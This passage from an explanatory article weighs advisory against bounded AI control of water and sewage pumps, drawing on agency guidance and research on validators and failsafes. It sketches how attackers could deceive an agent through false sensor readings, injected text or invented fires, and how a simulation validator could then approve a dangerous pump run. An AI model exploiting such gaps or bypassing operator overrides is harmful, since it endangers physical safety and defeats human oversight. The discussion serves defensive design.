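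In the guidance, the agencies advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because models can be unreliable or invent plausible falsehoods. They define safety as physical safety. The case against using models for these decisions is stronger when an attacker supplies the falsehoods.

The wording doesn't prohibit all control by AI, but the agencies advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene. They also want failsafes that return a process to conventional automation or manual control. It isn't clear whether filling a tank is a safety decision. A reasonable reading is that the agent may choose when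 to pump, but the float switch must determine when pumping has become dangerous.

The guidance's version history still lists only the December 2025 text. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced related guidance on agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Six of the nine agencies wrote it, all except the FBI and the German and Dutch agencies. It mainly covers ordinary IT systems and refers readers to the December document for OT.

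The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is stricter about what agents should do. It names the confused deputy as a risk and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It recommends constraints that agents can't override, and says that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. By this standard, changing a sewage pump's setpoint without approval would be hard to justify.

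It also recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people. This is sensible for most office work, but a plant has to define "stop" for each machine. If the agent at Station 4 turned the pump off when it was uncertain, the well would keep filling.

### When a limit blocks the right action

Limits have a drawback in emergencies, when the right action may be one that nobody planned for. Suppose the tank holds 150 cubic metres and firefighters start drawing 80 an hour. With the pump adding 50 an hour, the water would last five hours. If the three-hour limit turns the pump off, the remaining 60 cubic metres last only 45 minutes, and the firefighters run out of water an hour and a quarter earlier than they would have with the pump running.

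The float switch wouldn't cause this problem, because it acts only when the tank is nearly full. A limit based on the dangerous condition itself usually blocks fewer useful actions than one based on a rough substitute such as running time, but it needs a trustworthy measurement, whereas a time limit needs only a clock.

The utility could let the duty operator override the time limit. The agent must not be able to use this override, or an attacker could deceive it into doing so. An attacker might also invent a fire to persuade the operator to use it. The operator can phone the fire service to check. The float switch should stay active whatever the operator decides, since no fire requires overfilling the tank.

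Conventional automation has a related weakness. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, point out that it responds dependably to the faults its designers expected but has no prepared response to others. Plant operators currently handle unexpected faults by interpreting alarms, diagrams and procedures, and a language model might help because it can use the same material. An agent would therefore be most useful in the situations where limits written beforehand are most likely to be wrong.

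### Advice or bounded control

Some people conclude that an agent in a plant should only advise. SANS warns against going home and leaving AI to run and secure a control system. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) suggests a gradual approach in which agents first advise on non-critical matters and may later receive direct control.

An agent that can only advise can't start a pump, so a deception has to fool the operator as well. If a tank takes four hours to overflow, waiting a few minutes for the operator's approval does almost no harm. But the extra protection depends on what the operator checks. People approve most of what agents propose, and an operator who sees only a false reading will probably approve a six-hour pump run. CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

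Others accept bounded control, in which the agent's decisions take effect automatically within limits that it can't change. Vyas and colleagues describe a design of this kind:

1. The language model proposes an action, such as a new setpoint or a route to a safe operating mode.
2. A separate validator checks it, either against rules about the plant or in a simulation that starts from the plant's current state.
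3. If the validator accepts the proposal, the system carries it out. If not, the model gets the reason and tries again.
4. After a fixed number of failures, an engineered safety fallback takes over.

Conventional controllers still run the equipment, and existing interlocks stay in place. Vyas and colleagues say the model never has the authority to execute anything, but this is limited reassurance if an accepted proposal needs no human approval. They recognise that injected text becomes a credible threat once the model reads documents from the plant. They offer software for testing such designs but report no results on how well the validator stops attacks.

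The simulation is good at rejecting proposals that don't suit the plant's real state, but only if its starting data is accurate. If a false reading showed 300 cubic metres of room in the tank, the simulation would show the six-hour run ending with the tank exactly full, and might accept the proposal. The float switch would still stop the pump, because it responds to the water, not the reading.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) considers what it would take to move a model still closer to direct control. The model would have to be fast enough, a certified safety filter would have to keep the system stable whatever the model did, and engineers would have to know a bound on the model's errors. The last condition is especially hard to meet when an attacker may be choosing the inputs.

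Under both positions, the model should not be the last protection against physical harm. They differ on routine actions within the limits, and the answer can vary between machines at the same utility. David C's test, which supposes that an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, helps distinguish these machines. At the tank, which has working floats at the top and bottom and a limit on how often the pump may start, the attacker could waste electricity and wear out the pump somewhat faster. Many utilities could accept that risk in return for automatic filling. At Station 4, if the spare pump is away for repair and a storm is coming, a permitted setpoint change could use up the space needed to hold sewage if the remaining pump failed. A float switch can't replace the missing pump, so the agent should only recommend the change and let the operator decide.
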